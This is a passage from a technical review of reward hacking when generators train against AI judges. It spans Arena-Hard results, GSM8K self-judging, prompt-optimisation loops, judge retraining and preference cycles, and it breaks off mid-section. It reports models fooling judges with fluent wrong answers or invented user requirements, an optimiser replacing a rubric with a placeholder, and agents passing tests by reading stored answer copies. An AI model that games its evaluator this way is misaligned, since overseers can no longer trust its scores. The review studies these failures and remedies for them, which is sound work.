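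The outputs also misled a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The Llama generator scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to o3 (92.4%), both leading models in 2025, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. A version trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, almost level with o3. This version's outputs attributed extra requirements to the user and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark the rival answer down for ignoring them.

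Developers usually choose a judge by how well it agrees with trusted ratings. In these experiments agreement was a poor guide to what happened in training:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge (100 = perfect) | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Over-optimised |
| The same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Over-optimised |
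| Reasoning, 4 billion, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Over-optimised |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, after imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, after imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The two judges with 4 billion parameters differed by less than a point in agreement, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning led to rising gold scores. Over-optimisation was also worse with a judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning than with one that averaged 200, and neither did as well as the judge that averaged 982.

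The most likely explanation is that the judge picked up the gold judge's blind spots by imitating it. An ordinary judge makes errors that the gold judge does not, and when a generator exploits them, its gold score falls, which reveals the over-optimisation. A judge that reasons like the gold judge makes fewer such errors, so the generator learns to produce outputs that both judges overrate, and the two scores rise together. Closer agreement between the judges does not narrow the gap between the gold judge's scores and what people want.

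A stronger judge is therefore a safe gold standard only as long as its weaknesses differ from those of the judge in the loop. Training one on the other's reasoning makes such a difference unlikely. Adding a third language model may not help, as the Arena-Hard scores show. The gold judge's size didn't protect it either, because the generator had more than a million scored attempts to find something that worked. The judges in this experiment date from 2025, so it doesn't show that models from late 2026 would accept the same outputs. But these outputs were absurd enough for a person to reject at a glance, and a subtler exploit might survive a quick reading.

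### Judges without a reference answer

When mathematics problems have known answers, a solution's wording cannot influence its gold score. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used school problems from GSM8K to test what happens when the judge cannot see those answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote several solutions to each problem and judged them itself, and DPO training then favoured the accepted solutions over the rejected ones. Zhou also restricted the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

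Training raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a control run, Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the known answers. The judge's pass rate then stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about three points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from DPO.

The size of the possible error follows from simple bookkeeping:

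pass rate = accuracy × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

The pass rate can exceed the accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, even if the judge accepts everything. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and the observed gap was 73.5. When Zhou let the models reason at length, 76% to 88% of their answers were right at the start, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. A loop is most exposed to inflated pass rates where its generator is often wrong, which tends to be where people most want an improvement.

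The generator and judge were the same model, but the new errors misled other models too. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of the generator's wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards, while Qwen3-14B went from 57% to 77%. Requiring unanimous approval from three model families still let through 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% across three runs. When Zhou used that unanimous verdict as the training reward, the panel went from accepting 41% of wrong answers to accepting 73%, and a judge outside the panel did even worse. Like ensembles of reward models, the panel could not catch errors that its members shared.

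When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's, which it could still see, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers on a sample of 128 problems. It had accepted 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer and reject if unsure. If the judge's answer is independent, it accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7%. A version used as a training reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate, accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers.

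This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answers are easy to compare. It would not help much with the Reddit summaries, since two good summaries of a post can differ in almost every word.

### Does the judge or the gap set the pace?

How fast a generator learns to exploit its judge might depend on the judge's ability or on how far the judge is ahead of the generator. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these two explanations by pairing two generators with eight judges in twelve combinations. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of a held-out set of GSM8K problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They were asked whether a solution's final answer was correct and replied yes or no, without seeing a reference answer. Training used GRPO without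 a KL penalty.

For each combination, Wang fixed an acceptance threshold before training so that the judge passed 80% of correct answers. With F for the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and F₀ for that share before training, exploitation is

fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

The fooled fraction is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. For the larger generator and a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters, F rose from 0.22 to 0.54, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.41.

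Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The gap between judge and generator was logit(AUC) − logit(generator's accuracy), where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)).

Average accuracy on the held-out problems never rose by more than four points in any combination, and it fell sharply under weak judges. A judge of 1 billion parameters went from accepting 62% of the smaller generator's answers to accepting 100%, while the accuracy of those answers fell from 33% to 2%. The wrong answers that judges accepted were typically fluent and confident, but set up the problem incorrectly or contained an arithmetic error. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger generator gained 5.4 points. The smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judge can't be the only reason it failed to improve.

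In the comparisons that Wang had planned in advance, exploitation came sooner when the gap was wider, whereas a wider gap should have delayed it if the gap set the pace. The smaller generator and its 3-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 2.40, and the larger generator and its 7-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 1.49. The fooled fraction reached 0.3 after about 17 steps in the first pairing and 45 in the second, and it reached 0.5 after 26 and 90 steps. In another planned comparison, exploitation took 14 steps with the wider gap and about 22 with the narrower one.

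Across the twelve combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower final fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less, but size predicted this poorly across families. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had final fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, depending on the family.

The evidence on speed is weaker. Wang found no correlation with speed distinguishable from zero for either the judge's AUC or the gap, and twelve combinations are too few to separate the two statistically. The planned comparisons are evidence against the gap as the main cause, but they don't prove that ability is the main cause instead. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as their generators. Wang cites Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that exploitation got worse when the judge was weaker than the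 generator. The one combination with a smaller judge couldn't test this properly, because that judge solved the problems about as well as the generator did.

### Exploitation without training

Picking a judge's favourite from many candidates can exploit the judge's errors even if the generator's parameters never change. Zhou had a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them without seeing the unit tests. With one candidate per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. With the judge's favourite of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Making the judge write its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. It slightly increased the gap for the smallest judge, whose own solutions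 were mostly wrong.

Rewriting a text in response to criticism can have the same effect. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 personal essays for college applications. In each of five rounds, one instance of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 scored the essay and suggested improvements, and another instance of the same model revised it. Both instances followed a rubric covering grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. Three people rated each version from 1 to 10 under the same rubric, and no rater saw more than one version from the same sequence of revisions.

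With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human ratings levelled off after one revision or eventually declined. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human ratings of its later essays were rising.

Pan and colleagues then tested how the judge's memory of earlier rounds affected its scores. When a fresh instance of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, its ratings stayed close to the human ones. The researchers also varied how many previous rounds the writer and the judge could see. When both saw one round or both saw three, the judge's scores diverged from the human ratings, and more so with three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Whether the two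 saw the same history mattered more than how long it was, perhaps because a shared history led both to misread the rubric in the same way. The experiment used 2023 models and never paired a writer and a judge from different models, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over.

A loop can also revise a program around a model and keep whichever version scores best. In MemPro, for example, an AI agent repeatedly rewrites the software that stores and retrieves another model's past conversations. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran MemPro for fifteen rounds with two selection scores in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*. One was word-overlap F1, which balances the share of an answer's words that occur in the reference answer against the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. The other was a language model's verdict on how the answer compared with the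 reference.

F1 rewards brevity as well as correctness. If the reference is "7 May 2023", the same three words score 1, while "She joined that support group on 7 May 2023" scores only 0.5. A judge that compares meanings should accept both. On 1,386 questions that neither run had used for selection, the gains over the starting version were:

| Score used for selection | Gain in F1 (points) | Gain in judged accuracy (points) |
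|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | 5.70 | 0.29 |
| Language-model judge | 3.17 | 5.56 |

Each run gained most on the score used to select it. The run selected by F1 barely improved in judged accuracy, so much of its gain may have come from phrasing answers more like the references. The comparison needs repeating because it used a single run of each kind on one division of the questions, and the gain in judged accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across four shorter runs with the judge.

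The judged gains aren't pure improvement either. When Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rescore the same answers, the gain shrank for all three judge-selected versions they checked, in one case from 2.74 points to −0.15. Random variation in the judge can't explain this, because rescoring fixed answers with the original judge changed fewer than 1% of the verdicts.

### Prompt-optimisation loops and program checks

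Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, ran loops that rewrite prompts for several months on contract review, compliance checks and ratings of code quality. A language model, the optimiser, proposes each change to a prompt, and the loop keeps the change if the score on test cases does not fall.

In one compliance task, a judge compared an agent's explanation of a faulty clause with a human reviewer's. The optimiser exploited the judge's sensitivity to certain terms by rewriting the prompt so that every explanation began with them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faults.

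Other failures started outside the judge. A data-loading error had marked some faulty contracts as compliant, and the loop deleted correct tax rules from the prompt to match those labels. In a loop meant to improve a judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program couldn't parse the resulting replies, so it recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the average human rating than the judge's earlier scores were, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the prompt with the placeholder.

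Rewriting the rubric did little to improve the judge. On 54 code repositories, its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 46.3% of the time at the start and 42.6% after four revisions. The match rate then rose to 51.9% when Wahi made the judge give its reasons before its score. Wahi considers this the only change that worked, but the judge matched just three more repositories than it had at the start.

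Wahi's main remedy is to let programs overrule the judge. Before a change takes effect, a program limits how much text it may alter, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and checks that the output will still have the expected format. A language model then reviews the change, but it can't approve anything the program has rejected. The system then reruns the test cases and undoes the change if the pass rate has dropped. In about 50 rounds, these checks intervened 13 times. Six of those interventions reversed changes the language model had approved, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

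Another check is a test case that no honest answer can pass. Wahi discovered its value by accident, when a mistake in writing one case meant that agents could pass only by reporting an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some agents passed because they had found stored copies of the expected answers. They scored 100% on that set of cases, compared with 68.1% without access to the files.

The evidence for program checks is strongest where the program tests the result itself, as in Zhou and Wang's control runs that rewarded correct answers. Wahi's evidence is weaker because nearly all of it comes from single runs with one family of models, most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and a language model supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 repositories. Wahi documents failures that can happen, but not how often they do, and reports no controlled comparison with loops that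 lacked the checks.

Some of a judge's errors have no mechanical fix. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the discarding of errors as defensive. A limit on edits or a format check wouldn't correct that rating. Those measures might not have prevented the jump from 23.1% to 80.0% either. Setting some cases aside for a final test might not have revealed the problem, because the same judge would have scored them.

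## Drift when the judge changes too

A fixed judge goes out of date as the generator moves away from the outputs the judge learned from. The usual remedy is to retrain the judge with fresh labels on the new outputs. But then scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. A higher score may mean that the outputs improved, or only that the retrained judge gives higher scores to outputs of the same quality.

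### Why developers retrain the judge

The case for retraining goes back to early work on chat assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward models' predicted win rates matched people's actual choices less closely at high scores. An optimised generator's outputs mostly get high scores, so the judge is least reliable on the outputs it scores most often. The paper proposed collecting new comparisons of the current generators' outputs in each round, adding them to the old data, and training a new reward model and a new generator. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to those trained on the original data alone.

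Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured how much worse a judge can get if it isn't retrained while an image generator trains against it. The judge's scores at first had a rank correlation of 0.76 with those of an independent panel of reward models, but this fell to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point.

Retraining makes the score harder to read. Suppose the summariser's average score rises from 1.2 under the first judge to 2.0 under the second. With J for the judge and G for the summaries of each round, the rise has two parts:

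J₂(G₂) − J₁(G₁) = [J₂(G₂) − J₂(G₁)] + [J₂(G₁) − J₁(G₁)]

The first bracket compares new and old summaries under the same judge. The second is how much the old summaries' score changes when the judge changes. If the new judge gives the old summaries 1.9, better summaries account for only 0.1 of the 0.8-point rise. With Bradley–Terry reward models, the second bracket may be meaningless, since each model's zero point is arbitrary. An engineer can separate the two parts with little extra work by keeping a set of old outputs and rescoring them with every new judge. Checking whether the new judge is right still takes a gold score.

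A judge can also become too closely fitted to one generator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work by McKinney and colleagues in which reward models trained alongside one generator could fail when a completely new generator trained against them.

### Four rounds of retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the first systematic study of over-optimisation across several rounds of retraining. The generator had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A fixed gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preference labels in place of people.

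In each round, the latest generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from the public AlpacaFarm dataset, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint and optimised the generator against it for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. Every 300 steps, they measured proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions.

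Each round required choosing which preference data to train on, which reward model to optimise, and how to initialise the generator.

For **the data**, they compared three options: only the latest round's comparisons, an equally large sample drawn from all rounds, and everything pooled. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. These divergences are very large, since best-of-60,000 reaches only about 10 nats. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond roughly 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive with all three options.

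The option that used only the latest data avoided the collapse, even though its reward model was never trained on more comparisons than the first round's was. Labelling the current generator's outputs therefore helps even when the amount of data stays the same. The extra advantage of pooling probably comes from having more data, because the equal-sized sample also covered every round but did only slightly better than the latest data alone.

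**The reward** could come from the latest reward model, from the mean or the lowest score of all the reward models so far, or from a single model with their averaged weights. With small reward models, averaging scores or weights was little better than using the latest model. With larger ones, the mean and the lowest score both did substantially better and came close to the results of pooling by the fourth round.

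Restarting from the base generator every round was the safest choice of **starting point**. Continuing from the previous round's generator did worst. That generator over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that used the same kind of data but restarted from the base improved with each round.

There are two likely reasons. Long optimisation had reduced the variety of the generator's outputs, so it had fewer alternatives to learn from. The KL penalty also measured distance from the start of the current round, so it didn't pull the generator back towards the base. Blending the weights from before and after each round was a compromise that improved on average but couldn't recover the runs that had over-optimised badly. Restarting, however, discards whatever the generator learned and limits how far training can go.

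Restarting and pooling also work well together, because a generator restarted from the base model produces ordinary outputs before optimised ones, and the pooled data covers the whole range.

The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds, but for most methods the gains flattened after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. The logarithmic returns measured by Aouad and colleagues would predict roughly this pattern when data is pooled across rounds, because the second round doubles the number of comparisons and it takes the third and fourth together to double it again.

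Wolf and colleagues also considered whether the process should eventually settle. A reward model is stable if training a generator against it, labelling the new outputs and retraining produces the same reward model. The standard convergence theorem requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the generator's outputs. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition. If two styles of answer score almost equally, a tiny change in the reward model can change which style takes over. Convergence therefore isn't guaranteed, and two learners that keep adapting to each other may cycle.

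The gold model labelled consistently and by the same standard in every round, which human labellers would not do. The advice on data and starting points should still apply, but the number of useful rounds may differ, particularly for generators hundreds of times larger.

### When the generator and the judge share weights

Some loops use the same model to generate and judge answers, as Zhou's did with mathematics problems. The judge then tends to make the same errors as the generator. Suppose a model has false beliefs that affect 10% of questions. It answers those questions wrongly and then marks its wrong answers correct, so undetected errors make up 10% of all answers. A separate judge with false beliefs affecting an unrelated 10% of questions would miss only a tenth of the errors, or 1% of all answers.

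Different models' errors can still be related, as Zhou's panel of three model families showed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring how much judges' errors overlap on the optimised generator's outputs.

When the generator and judge share weights that are still being updated, training the generator also changes the judge. Chen and Pan separated this effect from ordinary exploitation using Scale-RAE, a model that can both generate images and answer questions about them. The reward for each image was based on how strongly the model favoured "yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt. In one condition the judge used the weights being trained, and in the other it used a frozen copy of the original weights. Training was not meant to change the judge, so any change was a side effect of updating the generator.

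In both conditions the model's own score rose while the independent panel's score fell. On GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, the model lost 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. The images remained coherent and varied but departed from the prompts; for example, a white truck turned into a van.

Chen and Pan also had each judge rescore a fixed set of good and bad images throughout training. The frozen judge's AUC stayed at 0.812, while the shared judge's fell to 0.630 (0.5 is chance). Sharing therefore corrupted the judge, but about four-fifths of the loss on GenEval occurred without any corruption, so freezing a copy of the judge prevents only the smaller part of the loss.

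Retraining the judge on its own labels helped only briefly. Every 2,000 steps, Chen and Pan updated the frozen judge on current images that it had labelled itself. Its agreement with the outside panel recovered for a short time after each update, but over five rounds the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19. The labels contained no outside information about the judge's mistakes. It worked better to lock the judge after 250 steps and use the panel's score for one image in sixteen. On GenEval and a second benchmark, this beat a comparable external judge that scored every image.

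*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, October 2026) tests a milder form of sharing, in which unit tests supply the reward and the model learns to judge only as a side task. The experiments used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights that made up about 1% of the total. One run used GRPO on the unit-test results alone. The other also trained the same adapter to pick the better of two programs and to repair failing ones. Both runs trained on 311 short Python problems, and the main evaluation was a separate benchmark, HumanEval.

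| After five rounds | Tests only | Tests, judging and repair |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Tokens per training solution | About 180 | 95 |
| Pass rate in training | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Pass rate on HumanEval (79.6% before training) | 79.6% | 77.1% |

The side tasks increased the KL divergence about 34-fold, even though the run that included them had the stronger KL penalty. Solutions in that run shrank from 185 tokens in the first round to 95 in the fifth and 86 in the sixth. Batjargal and Tomuro suspect that the comparison task's one-token answers contributed to the shortening, but the repair task had twenty times the weight of the comparison task, so the cause is uncertain.

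Each run used a single random seed, and another seed could easily reverse the HumanEval gap of about four problems out of 164. Batjargal and Tomuro therefore put more weight on the divergence and the length, where the differences were large and grew steadily. Even these differences may partly reflect extra training, because the run with side tasks took more update steps and had no control run with the same number of steps. Because tests determined the reward, the study could not measure correlated errors. Its results suggest a separate problem with sharing, which is that learning a second role can move the generator far from its original behaviour even when the reward is sound.

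The argument for using one model as both writer and judge is that the two roles draw on the same knowledge. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trains one model both to write research reports and to select the criteria for scoring them, so that what it learns as a judge can also improve its writing. The judging role earns a reward based on consistency across reports, which is a weak safeguard because a judge can be consistently wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often fail to build a reliable internal judge from their own signals and need outside human preference data. In self-rewarding training, the candidates can also grow too alike to rank.

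### Replacing the judge only between epochs

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge improve during a search but replaces it only at set points. The system keeps an archive of AI agents, each made of code and prompts that a language model can edit to make a new version. Some agents do a task, such as writing papers, and others judge the results. The search runs in epochs. Within each epoch, one frozen judge scores all the work that needs judging, so the scores remain comparable.

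Meanwhile the search produces rival judges and tests them on examples with known verdicts, which Iacob and colleagues call the anchor. At the end of an epoch, a rival replaces the current judge only if it has a higher estimated accuracy on the anchor. The estimate is cautious: it is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution, so a judge that is right 90% of the time gets 0.64 after ten examples and 0.84 after a hundred. If every estimate is within η of the judge's true score on the anchor, a replacement can lower the true score by at most 2η.

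After replacing the judge, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and keeps the rest, such as unit-test results. It rescores an old agent only when the search returns to it. The checkpoints come at powers of two, so even rescoring everything at each checkpoint would take at most twice the total number of evaluations in the search.

For reviewing papers, the anchor was a set of human decisions to accept or reject. A comparison search with a fixed criterion produced a reviewer that agreed with 88% of these decisions on 100 held-out human-written papers and accepted 45% of the papers. But it accepted 64% to 86% of AI-written papers, depending on which agent wrote them. The anchor couldn't reveal this difference because it contained no AI-written papers.

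Iacob and colleagues corrected this with an adversarial pool. When a new reviewer replaces the old one, the AI-written papers that the old one accepted go into the pool, and competing reviewers in the next epoch score points for rejecting them. Rejecting the pool counts for a quarter of a reviewer's score, accuracy on papers that people rejected for another quarter, and accuracy on papers that people accepted for half. The strict wording of the winning reviewer's instructions had appeared early in the search, so the pool helped by changing which reviewer won.

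The new reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the writers that had evolved with the system's reviewers. It agreed with human decisions on 80% of the test papers, eight percentage points less than the lenient reviewer. People had accepted exactly half of the 100 test papers, so these figures imply that the new reviewer accepted 31 of those 50 and one of the 50 that people had rejected. Nineteen of its 20 disagreements with people were therefore rejections of papers they had accepted.

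Equal acceptance rates also don't prove that AI-written and human papers are treated equally. Every AI-written paper in the pool is counted as one that deserved rejection, but no human expert rated them. Equal rates would be too lenient on the AI-written papers if they were worse than the human ones, and too harsh if they were better.

Further runs with another model removed parts of the system one at a time. With a reviewer that never changed, the writer eventually had all 75 of its validation papers accepted, so the search had nothing left to improve. Without erasure, outdated scores accumulated until replacements stopped. Reviewers agreed with the anchor 91% to 95% of the time in the versions that allowed replacement, and 78% of the time in the version that didn't. The differences among the versions with replacement were well within the margin of error, so the evidence for replacement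 is stronger than the evidence for erasure or the pool.

It is harder to tell how much the changing judges improved the agents they judged. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the coder from a search with an evolving code reviewer solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), against 21 (75.0%) for the coder from a search without one. The search with the reviewer had found its best coder before the last reviewer took over, and every earlier reviewer accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so the reviewers' verdicts can explain little of the gain. Edits to code that the coder and reviewer shared are a more plausible explanation.

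### Freezing the judge during adaptation

A system may have known verdicts for some tasks but not for the ones it has to adapt to. Teng, Cai and An (2026) address this case in *JET* by improving the judge first and then freezing it. They tested the method on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The judge was a program that extracted evidence from the record of a shopping session, consulted a language model and adjusted the resulting score. Over 20 rounds, another model rewrote this program to predict the known rewards for clothing purchases more accurately. The frozen judge then guided 40 rounds of rewrites to a shopping agent on 500 tasks in other categories, such as garden and beauty products.

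In five runs that started from an unoptimised agent, the average true reward rose from 0.32 to 0.78 with the evolved judge. With a judge that followed a fixed rubric, it reached 0.70. On 500 new tasks, the agent optimised with the evolved judge averaged 0.79 and bought exactly the right item in 50.6% of cases, compared with 0.70 and 37.2% for the agent optimised with the fixed rubric.

The frozen judge didn't show the usual signs of over-optimisation. Its average score for the selected agents was 0.75, slightly below their true reward, and in all five runs it picked the best agent the search had produced. In a separate check, it scored complete failures too high, at 0.30 to 0.40 on average, compared with 0.15 under the rubric. A longer search might have exploited this, but such failures made up less than 5% of cases.

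The evolved judge's advantage over the rubric may be smaller than it appears from these results. In a separate series of five runs with the same tasks and search budget, the evolved judge led to an average reward of 0.70, about what the rubric achieved in the main experiment.

Teng and colleagues' second test was pushing a block onto a target. The judge recovered the exact scoring formula, which depends only on the visible positions of the block and the target. An exact judge has no errors to exploit, so it doesn't need updating. In both tests, the scoring rule stayed the same while the tasks or the physical conditions changed. If the rule had changed, a frozen judge would have kept applying the old one.

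### When to freeze, replace or keep updating

In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) compared several schedules in a world small enough to measure exactly. The generator and judge were small neural networks. The generator had 4,096 possible outputs, each a four-token sequence with a fixed quality hidden from the judge.

| Judge | Final quality | Judge's correlation with true quality |
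|---|---|---|
| Updated with every generator update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Reset periodically to its starting state | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per ten generator updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with corrections from a few true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Corrected throughout with the true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

When the judge was updated constantly, quality stopped rising after the first round while the judge's scores kept climbing. Freezing the judge preserved its accuracy but barely improved the outputs. The best practical results came from a judge that changed more slowly than the generator and received some outside correction. For most of these methods, Sarr reports the best of several settings, which makes them look somewhat better than they are. The experiment also doesn't involve language. Its results are consistent with Chen and Pan's conclusion that updates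 without outside labels are the dangerous ones.

A loop can also update only part of the judge. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model fixed and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent outputs and can propose one new penalty for a pattern that the reward model seems to reward. A second language model checks every output against the current list, and each match lowers the output's score by 0.5 points. The system drops penalties that no longer apply.

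Without penalties, a counselling model came to start about 60% of its replies with "Okay", and almost every story by a creative-writing model contained the word "galactic". Late in training, the average benchmark score for counselling was 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without them. For stories, it was 60.8 with penalties and 56.0 without them. Retraining the reward model on the habits the method had discovered did not prevent reward hacking, so new labels are not always enough. The list of habits is also practical because an engineer can read it to see what has changed.

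Freezing the judge is justified when the scoring rule will stay the same, the judge has proved accurate on labelled examples, and the search is short or mild enough that the outputs stay similar to those examples. JET's shopping experiment met these conditions. Chen and Pan's experiment with a frozen judge didn't meet the last one, and the judge's rising scores didn't reveal the problem. A frozen judge therefore needs regular checks against an outside score.

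For longer training, the evidence favours replacing the judge at set points, provided that each new judge is trained or tested on labels from outside the loop. Developers should keep the old comparisons, restart the generator from the base if it has over-optimised, and discard or recompute the old judge's scores. All of this takes labels and computing time, and Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit may shrink after about three rounds.

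Continuous updating has the weakest support. *CoRe* (2026) uses it for video, refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples throughout training. This makes sense if the generator changes so quickly that a judge would be outdated before its next scheduled replacement, and if trusted information arrives quickly enough to correct the judge. When the only new labels are the judge's own verdicts, a frozen copy is safer. If the generator and judge share weights, the reward should also come from a frozen copy, with outside scores for at least some of the outputs.

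## Cycling when the judge's preferences run in a circle

A loop can cycle through the same outputs even if the judge never changes and the generator never exploits a flaw in it. Intransitive preferences are enough to cause this, as when the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In the summariser, suppose A is terse notes, B is a dense paragraph and C is a plain narrative, and the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. If the generator starts with terse notes, the loop moves to narratives, which usually beat them. It then moves to dense paragraphs, which usually beat narratives, and then back to terse notes, which usually beat dense paragraphs.

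The log records three rounds in a row, each won by 70% to 30%. Under a Bradley–Terry model, after three such wins the last version would beat the first in 93% of comparisons. It actually wins 50%, because the two versions write in the same style.

If the judge preferred some other available style D to A, B and C, the loop could move to D and stay there instead of cycling among the three.

### How a reward model hides the circle

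A Bradley–Terry model can't represent a circle. Fitting one makes each style's expected number of wins equal to the observed number. Each style wins 70% of its comparisons against one rival and 30% against the other, so if each pair is compared equally often, all three styles win half their comparisons and get the same score.

The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair, a three-way tie, although the judge has a clear preference in each pair. Its average loss is 0.693. Predicting the true percentages would give a loss of 0.611, and an engineer could easily attribute a gap of that size to noisy labels.

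The result is different if the loop collects new comparisons each round and uses only those. While the generator writes in style A, the comparisons are between A and B and between A and C. The fitted scores are 0.85 for C, 0 for A and −0.85 for B, so training moves the generator to C. This reward model also predicts that C beats B 84% of the time, although B actually beats C 70% of the time. The next round's comparisons correct that error and move the generator to B, and the round after that moves it back to A. The generator therefore cycles even though each reward model ranks the styles in a consistent order. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds, which Wolf and colleagues found helpful against over-optimisation, would eventually balance the three pairs and replace the cycle with a tie.

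### Where circles come from

The Marquis de Condorcet described the best-known source of circles in the eighteenth century. Voters whose own preferences are perfectly consistent can produce a circular majority. Suppose three readers rank the summaries by different criteria:

| Reader's main criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | A | B | C |
| Coverage of the post | B | C | A |
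| Ease of reading | C | A | B |

Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. None of the readers has made a mistake, so more careful readers wouldn't remove the circle. A single judge can produce the same circle if it checks all three criteria and chooses the summary from each pair that wins on two of them.

If these readers vote on every pair, A beats B every time. If the loop sends each comparison to one reader at random, A beats B only two-thirds of the time. No pool of consistent readers can exceed two-thirds on all three pairs. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%. In the main example they add up to 210%, so random assignment of consistent readers can't explain them, but a judge that counts criteria and slips 30% of the time could.

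Disagreement doesn't usually lead to a circle. If three readers each ranked three summaries at random, the majority's preferences would be circular in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%.

A single inconsistent judge can produce circles more often. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce one a quarter of the time. The order of presentation can also cause circles. If a judge always picks the first summary it sees, and sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, its verdicts form a circle whatever the summaries contain. Repeating each comparison in the opposite order would reveal three ties.

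A judge's criterion can also depend on which pair it is comparing. Suppose a judge picks the summary that covers more, unless one is much longer, in which case it picks the shorter one. It may then prefer a long summary to a medium one and the medium one to a short one, but the short one to the long one. Swapping the order in which the summaries are shown wouldn't remove this circle.

### What happens when the generator shifts gradually

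Training usually shifts probability from one style to another instead of switching all at once. A standard model of this is the multiplicative-weights update:

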